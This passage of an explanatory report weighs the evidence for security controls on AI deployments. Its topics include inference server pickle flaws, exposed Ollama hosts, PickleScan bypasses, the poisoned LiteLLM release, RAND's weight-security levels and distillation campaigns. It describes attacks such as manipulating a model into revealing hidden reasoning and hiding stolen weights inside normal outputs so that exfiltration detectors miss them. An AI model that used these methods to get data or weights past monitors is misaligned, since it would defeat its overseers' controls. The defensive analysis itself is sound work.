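Field data avoid some of these problems because the attackers are real. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviews studies of this kind for ordinary IT. It uses Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls, to explain why analysis on paper is not enough. Researchers picked 200 known vulnerabilities at random, found that 137 could affect four imaginary firms, and judged that the controls at least partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of those 137. But they assumed that the firms installed updates on time, and their random sample did not reflect how real attackers choose vulnerabilities. Attackers pick the ones that suit them and exploit only about 5 per cent of those known. A control mapping based only on analysis on paper has the same weakness.

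Woods and Seymour included a study only if its data came from real systems exposed to real attackers, it examined security controls, and it measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. They found 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, and extracted 128 variables from them. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, Woods and Seymour compared how controls ranked within each study rather than the absolute size of the effects.

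Reducing the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, ranked first. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, firms that used "hardening techniques", such as closing unneeded connections, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next best control. Installing updates quickly ranked second, and was the second strongest predictor of claims in separate scans of firms' networks by two rival companies. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with a single unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely to claim.

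Both results make technical sense, since attackers cannot use a service that is switched off or a hole that an update has closed. But the ranking may overstate how well these controls work, for two reasons. First, scans from outside can detect open connections and old software but not what happens inside a firm, so researchers have studied these controls more. Second, attack surface partly reflects a firm's size. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3 per cent more.

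Two-step login gave the oddest result. A Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk of an attacker taking over an individual account by 99 per cent, but in Marsh's data on whole organisations it had the smallest effect of 11 controls. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms apply it unevenly, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. They conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. A table that only records which controls a firm has would therefore miss the more important factor.

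### Why better-defended firms can appear to suffer more

A simple comparison of firms with and without a control can give the opposite of the right answer. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) showed that simple statistics can link more security spending, or more updating, with more compromise. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but attract many attackers, so they may suffer more incidents than a bakery with no security. Woods and Böhme found that security does help to explain which firms are compromised once researchers account for each firm's threat and exposure.

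Timing causes a second distortion, because firms often buy defences after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 US organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that had not. In 2018 the two groups had nearly identical defences, and their products covered about 1.5 of five basic security functions. By 2022 the attacked firms covered 2.4 and the others 1.9. Someone with only the 2022 figures could wrongly conclude that broad defences attract attacks.

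In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a survey of 993 Israeli firms. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. The researchers then used an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences how many precautions a firm takes but should affect incidents only through them. They used whether a firm had fully followed government guidance issued in 2017, at least two years before the incidents in the survey. With this method, they estimated that taking more precautions reduced incidents. For the most exposed firms, adopting six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent.

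This is much better evidence than the raw comparison, though not conclusive. Firms that follow more than 140 pages of guidance may also be careful in other ways, which would make the precautions look more effective than they are. The researchers also counted precautions without drawing conclusions about particular ones, so the result supports basic security in general but not the pairing of any particular defence with a vulnerability.

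### How far ordinary IT data apply to AI

Woods and Seymour's findings apply fairly directly to the inference server, because its makers issue updates and a company can switch off the parts it does not need.

They apply poorly to prompt injection, which no update removes and which arrives through an inbox that must stay open for the assistant to do its job. Woods and Seymour make a similar point about deepfakes: none of the controls they reviewed would stop someone from imitating a chief executive, because the imitator doesn't need to break into the network. The company could think of removing an unnecessary tool from the assistant as reducing its attack surface. This is sensible advice, but it rests on an analogy, and the insurance figures do not measure the effect of removing tools.

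### Findings from incidents

An investigation of one attack can show in detail how the attacker got in and which controls failed to stop it. It also shows that the attack works outside a laboratory. It cannot give a failure rate for those controls, because nobody knows how many other attacks they stopped. Romanosky (2019) argued that a breach does not by itself prove that a firm had too little protection, since preventing every breach would cost more than it was worth.

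An absence of reports is even harder to interpret. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary, where no reports from 99 per cent of a city's residents is good evidence that burglary is rare, and much better evidence than no reports from 10 per cent of them. If the company has no record of prompt injection, the filter may be working, nobody may have tried an injection, or nobody may have read the logs.

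### Five questions to ask about a pairing

1. Who tested the control? Several of the studies of two-step login came from companies that provide it. Woods and Seymour point out that a vendor is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product does not work.
2. Against what attacker? In a Google study, login checks tied to a user's device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing (fraudulent messages) but 76 per cent of targeted ones. For AI systems, it matters most whether the attacker could revise the attack, and for how long.
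3. On which system? In the red-teaming contest, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A company that switches to a cheaper model should therefore repeat its tests.
4. When? Woods and Seymour discarded studies from before 2017 because threats such as ransomware had changed so much since then. Results for AI systems can go out of date much faster.
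5. What risk is left over? The answer should give a success rate for each kind of harm, over a realistic number of tries. CAISI's average of 57 per cent combined sending a harmless email with stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom for them.

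## Hardening the software that runs the model

The two controls with the most support in the insurance data were closing off what outsiders can reach and installing updates quickly. Both apply to the software around a model: the inference server, the frameworks that connect the model to tools, the files that hold the weights, and the packages that all of these depend on. Flaws in this software usually have version numbers and fix dates, so evidence about them is easier to check than evidence about what happens inside the model. Updating does not always help, though, because some flaws in 2026 had no update to install, and in one attack the newest release was the malicious one.

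### One flaw copied between six projects

In 2024, researchers at the security software company Oligo Security examined Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its language models. They found that it accepted network messages in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, without checking who had sent them. A pickle includes instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries out those instructions when it loads the pickle. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore run their own code on the machine.

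Meta fixed this in October 2024 by switching to JSON, a format that holds only data. The researchers then found nearly the same code in other products. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* explains that developers had copied and adapted whole files from one project to the next. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used inference server, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". The table shows each project's status when The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings that November.

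| Software | Fix | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Replaced the affected engine with a newer one | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete | – |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft, for research) | None | – |

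Seven months passed between Meta's fix and the one in vLLM. A company running vLLM in that period could have installed every update on the day it came out and still had the flaw, because updating Llama Stack doesn't fix copies of its code in other projects. Software inventories don't help much either, since they normally list packages by name and version, and a copied file has neither.

Changing the message format is a stronger fix than NVIDIA's check, which keeps strangers out only as long as the key stays secret. A JSON message contains no instructions to carry out, so using JSON instead of pickle removes the problem. Pickle has the same basic fault as a language model's prompt, since both mix data with instructions, but programmers can fix pickle's flaw completely because they have other formats to choose from.

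Security fixes can still take a long time. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published notes on SGLang in March, May and July 2026. Each described at least one new flaw of the same general type, in a different part of the program. Version 0.5.10, released by 7 April, fixed the March flaws. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) appeared on 18 May, 46 days after the centre notified the maintainers, who had neither replied nor released a patch. The July flaw also had no patch when its note was published. By then, according to CERT/CC, the maintainers had begun to move the code to msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

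Each flaw affected only installations that used a particular feature. On the day each of the last two notes came out, those installations had no update to install. Restricting who could reach the service did work, and all three notes recommend it. It also works against undiscovered flaws, because the attacker has to be able to send the server a message. It fails against an attacker who is already inside the company's network, for instance on an employee's infected laptop.

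### Isolating the server

Isolation limits what an attacker can do after getting in. The operator runs the inference server under its own restricted account, usually inside a container or a virtual machine, and gives it no stored passwords and few outgoing connections. In the March note, CERT/CC describes the attacker's code as running "in the context of the SGLang service", which means the attacker starts with the same permissions as that service.

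The company with the support assistant could block the inference server from accessing the mailbox and the refund system directly, and have a separate program with its own checks handle both. That would protect the correspondence stored in the mailbox, but an attacker who broke into the server could still read emails that later pass through the model and change the answers. The isolation can also fail. Containers share the host's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let an attacker out. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually harder to escape.

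The case for isolation is based on how operating systems enforce permissions, and we can't tell from the incidents in this section how much damage isolation prevents. The way permissions work is a reasonable basis for matching isolation to a vulnerability, but the case is weaker than for an upgrade that removes the flaw, as version 0.5.10 does.

### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama is a popular program for running downloaded models on one's own computer. By default it accepts connections only from the same machine. According to Briefly's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*, one small change to its settings opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 separate publicly exposed Ollama hosts.

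Researchers collected the figure of 175,000 hosts over 293 days, and Arghire (2026), in *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, reports that 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) had found only about 10,600 public hosts in September 2025, of which 1,500 answered a test question from the researchers. Much of the gap probably comes from counting every host seen over most of a year instead of those visible at about one time. A machine whose internet address changes may also be counted more than once. The 1,500 figure is the most useful for judging whether a login was missing, because the researchers tested whether those hosts would answer them.

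About 48 per cent of the 175,108 hosts reported supporting tool use. Tool support could make an open server much more dangerous, though a host that supports tools may not have any connected.

The fix is to undo the setting, or to put a firewall and a login in front of the server if staff need to reach it from elsewhere. On a single machine that takes minutes. A software update won't fix the problem, because the program is working as its owner configured it, so somebody has to notice the setting. A company that checks its own network should look beyond Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens), since Censys found more than a quarter of the instances on other ports.

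An open inference server also undermines controls elsewhere in the table. Suppose the company has put a good filter on its inbox and marked it as a defence against prompt injection. A stranger who can connect straight to the server bypasses the inbox, so the mark is correct only for attacks that arrive by email.

### Model files that run code

Pickle is also a risk in stored files. PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build and run models, has traditionally saved models in this format. Loading such a file can run code chosen by whoever made it, even if the model's weights are harmless.

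Many organisations scan model files before loading them. PickleScan, the best-known scanner, searches a file for signs of dangerous instructions. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws that let a malicious file through unnoticed, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* rates the severity of each at 9.3 out of 10. The flaws arose partly because PickleScan and PyTorch handled the same file differently, so the scanner could miss something that PyTorch would then load. According to The Hacker News, JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025 and the fix came out 72 days later, on 9 September.

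Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four other such flaws from earlier in 2025, which the maintainer fixed soon after hearing of them. JFrog and Sonatype both sell security products, so they have an interest in showing that a free tool falls short, but the maintainer's fixes confirm that the flaws were real. There is little reason to expect these seven to be the last, since JFrog's researchers argue that PyTorch gains new formats and features faster than scanners can adapt.

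A file format that cannot hold code is a stronger control than a scanner. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerabilities reported in PickleScan* recommends Safetensors, which stores the weights as plain arrays of numbers with a short description of their layout. The format gives the loader no instructions to carry out, so protection does not depend on a scanner recognising every dangerous file, including kinds that nobody has seen before. The evidence for using Safetensors against this vulnerability is the format's design. None of the seven scanner flaws would have mattered to a company that accepted only Safetensors files.

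Some models come with separate program files that the user has to run alongside the weights, and storing the weights in a safe format does not make those files safe. It also does not remove any backdoor that the model learned in training.

### A poisoned update

LiteLLM is a Python package that passes an application's requests to models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Coopersmith (2026) warned a security mailing list that day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, that one version contained a hidden script that stole passwords and keys every time Python started.

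VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that the attackers left the public source code alone and added their script only to the packages that people download, so reviewing the source code would not have caught it. LiteLLM's automated build system held the credentials for publishing on PyPI and also ran Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner. The attackers had already compromised Trivy and used it to get the credentials, which let them publish the malicious packages. A control mapping would have listed Trivy as a control, but would not have shown that it was also an outside program with access to valuable secrets. Running the scanner in a separate step, where it could not read the publishing credentials, would have prevented the attackers from getting them this way.

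The firm FutureSearch discovered the attack partly by luck, because a bug in the malicious code made it copy itself until a computer ran out of memory. Without that bug, according to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), the code would have run silently. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the second malicious version was released at 10:52 UTC. FutureSearch found the problem at 11:48, and PyPI blocked all downloads of LiteLLM at 13:38. In between, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with junk messages and used a maintainer's account to close it.

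The fix came quickly, less than three hours after that release. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* puts the package's normal traffic at about 3.4 million downloads a day, or roughly 425,000 in three hours. The number of victims was probably well below that, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many are set to use an older version. Victims who removed the malicious version also had to replace every stolen password and key, because the thieves kept whatever they had copied and could use those credentials until they were replaced.

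Pinning would have protected users. A project that pins its dependencies records the exact version of each package it uses, ideally with a fingerprint of the file, and installs only those versions until somebody changes the record. Only systems that installed or updated LiteLLM during those few hours were at risk. However, the record has to include indirect dependencies. FutureSearch got LiteLLM through a code editor plugin rather than by choosing to install it. Pinning the plugin alone would still have allowed a new version of LiteLLM to be installed.

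Pinning also conflicts with updating quickly, because a pinned package avoids new malicious releases but keeps its existing flaws. One compromise is to wait a few days before installing routine releases and to hurry only for security fixes that matter to one's own system. Waiting a single day would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM release. However, waiting only helps if somebody else installs the release first and notices the problem, and in LiteLLM's case somebody noticed because the attackers had made a mistake.

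### What a signature proves

Signing lets a downloader check where a model or a package came from. The publisher computes a fingerprint of the files, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The downloader computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check exposes a file that somebody has swapped or altered on the way.

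The mathematics behind signing is very reliable, but it proves only that whoever holds the key signed exactly these files, not that the files are safe. If a developer trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the backdoored model has a valid signature. The LiteLLM attackers had the publisher's own credentials, so if the build system had also signed each release automatically, the malicious versions might well have carried valid signatures too.

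Signing would therefore help protect the company against a tampered copy of its model on another website, if the original developer signs its releases and the company checks the signatures. If the developer does not sign, the company can record the hash of the copy it has tested and refuse any copy with a different hash. That catches later changes, but not tampering that was already present in the first download.

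### Proofs that software cannot crash

The testing so far leaves some doubt about attacks that nobody tried. Formal verification removes that doubt for a precisely stated property. Somebody describes the program and the property in mathematical terms, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the property always holds. This is the strongest evidence available for any pairing of defence and vulnerability in this field. Until recently, it was too expensive for most software. The best-known example, a small operating system kernel called seL4, has about 8,700 lines of code and took experts years to verify.

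In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the companies started from existing tests. In fuzzing, a test program feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for many open-source libraries.

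The researchers compiled each library with its test program into a single piece of machine code. They then expressed "this test does not crash" as a mathematical statement about that code. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. The proof covers every input up to the size limit, whereas fuzzing can only show that the inputs tried so far haven't caused a crash.

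When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the property for the patched version. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper that builds on this work, reports that the process uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. The guarantee covers only the patched version, so a company running the unpatched release of such a library still has the bug.

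EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the other conditions. The proofs cover 239 test programs, each running on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and inputs under 64 megabytes. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. Most companies' servers use other processors, mainly the x86 family, and an inference server handles many requests at once. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof for one x86 program, which Leip believes is the first of its kind.

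A more basic limit is that each proof covers a library only as the test program uses it. *Pre-QED* shows that such a proof can hold even when the library has bugs. If the test opens an image, reads it and closes it, the proof guarantees that this sequence never crashes, but it doesn't cover an application that tries to read the image again after closing it.

A proof checker cannot establish that the statement being proved is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a mathematical model may not match the real program, and that the property proved may not be what anyone wanted. They cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real systems were almost always valid in form but matched the code only about 46 per cent of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but their argument is sound. The risk of a mismatched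 model applies less to the Anthropic proofs, which concern the compiled machine code itself rather than an AI-written model of it. The risk of proving the wrong property still applies in full, since "does not crash" is a small part of what a library should do.

The cases above show the limits of such proofs. With the pickle flaws, each server loaded the message exactly as Python's rules require, so a proof that it never crashed could have held throughout. The open Ollama servers were running as their owners had configured them, and LiteLLM's source code was intact. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) proves that parts of a widely used compression library never access memory wrongly. Its proofs would not have stopped the 2024 backdoor in that library's project, which the paper notes came in through the release and build process.

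For the support assistant, the proofs are most relevant to the third-party libraries that decode images and other files, where attackers often exploit memory errors. A row in the table could list "memory errors in the image decoder", with a proof as evidence and the proof's conditions beside it. A broader entry, such as "flaws in the inference server", would go far beyond what anyone has proved.

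### The cost of patching faster

Every bug that AI finds has to be fixed in an update, and somebody has to install it. In October 2026 an alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a language used by websites worldwide, led to urgent calls for updates. In November a start-up used AI to find a bug in Java, and US authorities urged organisations to install Oracle's fix.

Updates sometimes break things. Suppose, with invented figures, that each update independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 20 updates a year then has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one outage, and a company that installs 200 has about a 63 per cent chance.

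A run of outages in November 2026 made many people wonder whether this was already happening. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations that companies and officials gave.

| Date | Who was affected | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | A "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft began to install in the summer |
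| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance; the director of national intelligence pointed to security patches |

Only the NSA's outage has a confirmed link to the rush to patch. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching that followed the PHP alert. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage but did not say what its network fix was for, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a security patch. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack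 caused them. The NSA case shows that faster patching can cause outages, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole series to it.

To reduce the risk that an update breaks something, companies usually try it on a test copy, then on a few machines, and keep the old version ready. This takes time, and an attacker can exploit the flaw the update fixes in the meantime. Some delay was acceptable in the past because attackers exploited only a small share of known vulnerabilities. That share may rise because AI makes it easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

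Closing network exposure also makes some updates less urgent. If outsiders can send messages to the company's inference server, the company has to install a fix for a flaw like SGLang's at once and accept the risk of an outage. If only the company's own mail program can reach the server, the fix can probably wait a few days for testing. A fix for a flaw in the image decoder cannot wait as long, because the mail program passes on pictures that customers attach to their emails.

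## Protecting model weights and private data from theft

Restricting access to the inference server blocks outsiders, but some thieves do not need to break in. An employee may already have access to the weight files, and a paying customer can collect large numbers of the model's answers.

Thieves also differ in what they take. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A competitor can instead imitate the model by sending it huge numbers of queries and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Other thieves want private data, such as customers' emails, rather than the model.

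One control rarely covers all of these losses, partly because they differ so much in size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which fills about 3.6 terabytes, while an email fills a few kilobytes. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of the model for years would let the email through instantly. Imitating a model through distillation doesn't require its files. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation gets round the cybersecurity and insider threat programmes in which US developers have invested heavily to protect their weights.

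### RAND's attack routes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the starting point for much of the later work on protecting weights. It lists 38 ways to steal them, in nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorised code, steal logins, attack the access control system, or bypass it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. They can also eavesdrop on networks, break into the building, tamper with suppliers' products, or bribe and threaten staff. The ninth category covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation.

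RAND also sorted attackers into five types by their resources and skill, and set a security level for each. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Regular updates, multi-factor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
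| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Output limits enforced by hardware, encryption during use, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

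The first two levels are mostly good ordinary IT practice. At level 3, the defender has to assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of an unreported flaw. At level 4, the defender no longer relies on software alone at critical points. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

To assign each measure to a security level, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each type of attacker, from 1 to 5. It generally placed a measure against an attack in the lowest level where the attack was rated above 1 for that level's attackers. Eight of the 38 attacks were rated 1 for the three weakest types of attacker and higher for a stronger type, so defences specific to those attacks are unnecessary until level 4 or 5.

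The list of attacks has better support than the levels. RAND looked for real cases of each attack and found them for the vast majority. The levels rest mainly on interviews with 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It did not test whether a system at level 3 keeps criminals out.

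The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more and more about the levels above. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company with a limited budget needs to know which measures provide most of the protection, but the experts agreed less on that than on which measures to include.

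A developer that says it has reached RAND's security level 3 is relying on its own interpretation, because RAND says its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. RAND has since extended the approach to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind training a model. It lists 44 attack routes for these insights and again uses five levels. It considers insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation.

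### Fewer people with access, and approval by more than one

Restricting access is meant to prevent theft by insiders and by outsiders who have stolen an insider's login. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A restricted interface reduces the conflict between giving researchers access to a model and protecting its weights. Researchers can send inputs and run experiments through a program that never releases the weight files, so a hundred people can work with the model while very few can copy it. If sensitive operations also require a second person's approval, one bribed employee or stolen password is not enough to steal the weights, provided the approver checks each request.

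These pairings are sensible, but they rest on reasoning and expert judgement, since RAND gives no failure rates for them. They also depend on a complete list of copies. If an unlisted old copy of the weights is on a test machine, a thief can take it without needing approval.

### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who has broken into the server still has to get the weights out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a paper on compressing text, gives the basic argument for capping outgoing data. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits. The 2025 paper also recommends that the server send messages only in response to outside requests.

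Brown and colleagues calculated how long a theft would take if the attacker had to hide the weights inside the model's normal answers. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction of that size left after compression, E the number of bits sent to each user per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The table uses their figures, with the upper limits they assume for the attacker: 200,000 accounts and a tenth of all the bits sent to them.

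| What the model sends to users | Time to steal the full model | Time if compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The researchers assume a 0.1 per cent chance each day that the defender notices the theft. For a text-only model, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is then about 0.2 per cent without compression and 83 per cent with it. A cap that seems safe for the uncompressed file may therefore be much too loose if the thief compresses it.

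Compressing a model that far damages it, but a thief can repair some of the damage with further training. In the experiments, the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent after it was compressed to about a fourteenth of its size and retrained. The score of a larger model, compressed to about a tenth of its size and retrained much less, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent. Nobody has shown that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would still work well after 32-fold compression, so the right-hand column is a reason for caution rather than a forecast.

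Tight output caps can also hinder customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits, which some called extremely useful and others called both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing text before sending it, which allows a lower cap for the same service because text generally compresses better than weights.

A cap protects large amounts of data, such as model weights, but not short secrets, such as passwords. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a further check that looks for answers the model would not normally produce. The check quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed used to generate each answer. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token and an assumed 500 tokens per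 response, they would have extracted 3,750 bits, enough for several passwords. Even the compressed model in the table is about 240 million times that size.

Brown and colleagues tried two other defences to make stolen weights less useful. One keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. However, they found a calculation that undoes much of the rearrangement and used it to recover a working layer, though rebuilding a whole model looked much harder. The other defence hides a watermark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made, which may help to identify a thief but does not prevent the theft. The watermark survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

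### Encryption during use

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. It is meant to protect against attackers who control the rest of the machine, such as a dishonest administrator at a cloud provider or a hacker who has taken over the operating system.

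RAND's experts strongly agreed that this would be a major improvement. In mid-2024, RAND still considered it "not production-ready" and listed it at level 4 with the qualifier "when available". Protection also depends on the hardware. A side-channel attack infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use, without reading the memory directly. RAND adds its advanced defences against these attacks, including deliberate noise and delays, only at level 5, and its experts differed widely on how feasible the attacks are. An attacker with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat the hardware protection, another of the 38 routes.

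Even perfectly secure hardware would not stop attackers from using a model's answers to imitate it, because users must be able to read those answers. It also would not protect private data that the model includes in an answer.

### Rate limits, account checks and imitation

Rate limits and account checks are the usual defence against distillation, which means training a copy of a model on the original's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) explains that the quality of the copy depends partly on how many answers its makers can collect. Slowing collection should therefore raise the cost of the copy or lower its quality.

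Limits on each account do little against a competitor with thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days in a campaign against OpenAI in July 2026. Those users averaged four prompts each, so a limit low enough to stop them would also block almost everyone else.

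Banning accounts has a similar weakness. Anthropic found that resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Looking for patterns across accounts worked better, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. This exposed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign still involved over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites their conduct in arguing for export controls, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

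US agencies have made similar accusations. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies. They recommend that providers detect unusual use, share information with each other, and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. If a provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer could get worse answers. The agencies also report that the companies already check the quality of answers to spot such countermeasures.

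The campaign against OpenAI specifically targeted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI stores in encrypted form and does not normally show to users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the attackers "did not break our encryption" but manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning in readable form. OpenAI fixed the flaw that allowed this. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity but, as Johnson notes, did not publish evidence.

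In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports success rates from OpenAI's own adaptive tests.

| Reasoning the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54% | 0.2% |
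| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A success rate of 0.9 per cent could still be too high against a thief who needs only one success. A distiller needs a large collection, and at that rate has to send about 25 times as many requests as before to get the same amount of reasoning from current requests, which gives detection systems much more to find. The comparison is between different models as well as different safeguards, and it doesn't measure distillation from ordinary visible answers, which users have to be able to read.

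### Private data in the weights and in the request

Leaks of private data from a model's training and leaks from the text it receives with a request need different controls.

If the company trains its support assistant on old correspondence, the model may memorise parts of it and repeat them to another customer. The weights have no access rules that reserve one email for the person who wrote it. Differential privacy, a way of adding noise during training, puts a mathematical limit on this. For any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

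P(result in S when training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S when training on D′).

The smaller ε is, the less one record can affect the result. If ε is 0.1, including an email can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 per cent. If ε is 8, the limit is a factor of nearly 3,000, which guarantees very little. Protection is also weaker for someone with many records. If each record is one email and ε is 0.1, a customer who sent 20 emails has a combined ε of 2, which raises the limit to a factor of about 7.4. A mapping that lists only "differential privacy" omits the figures that determine whether it protects anyone.

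More noise usually makes the model less accurate. For a support assistant, it is simpler to look up the relevant emails when a customer writes than to train on the correspondence. Deleting an email from a mailbox is also much easier than removing it from trained weights.

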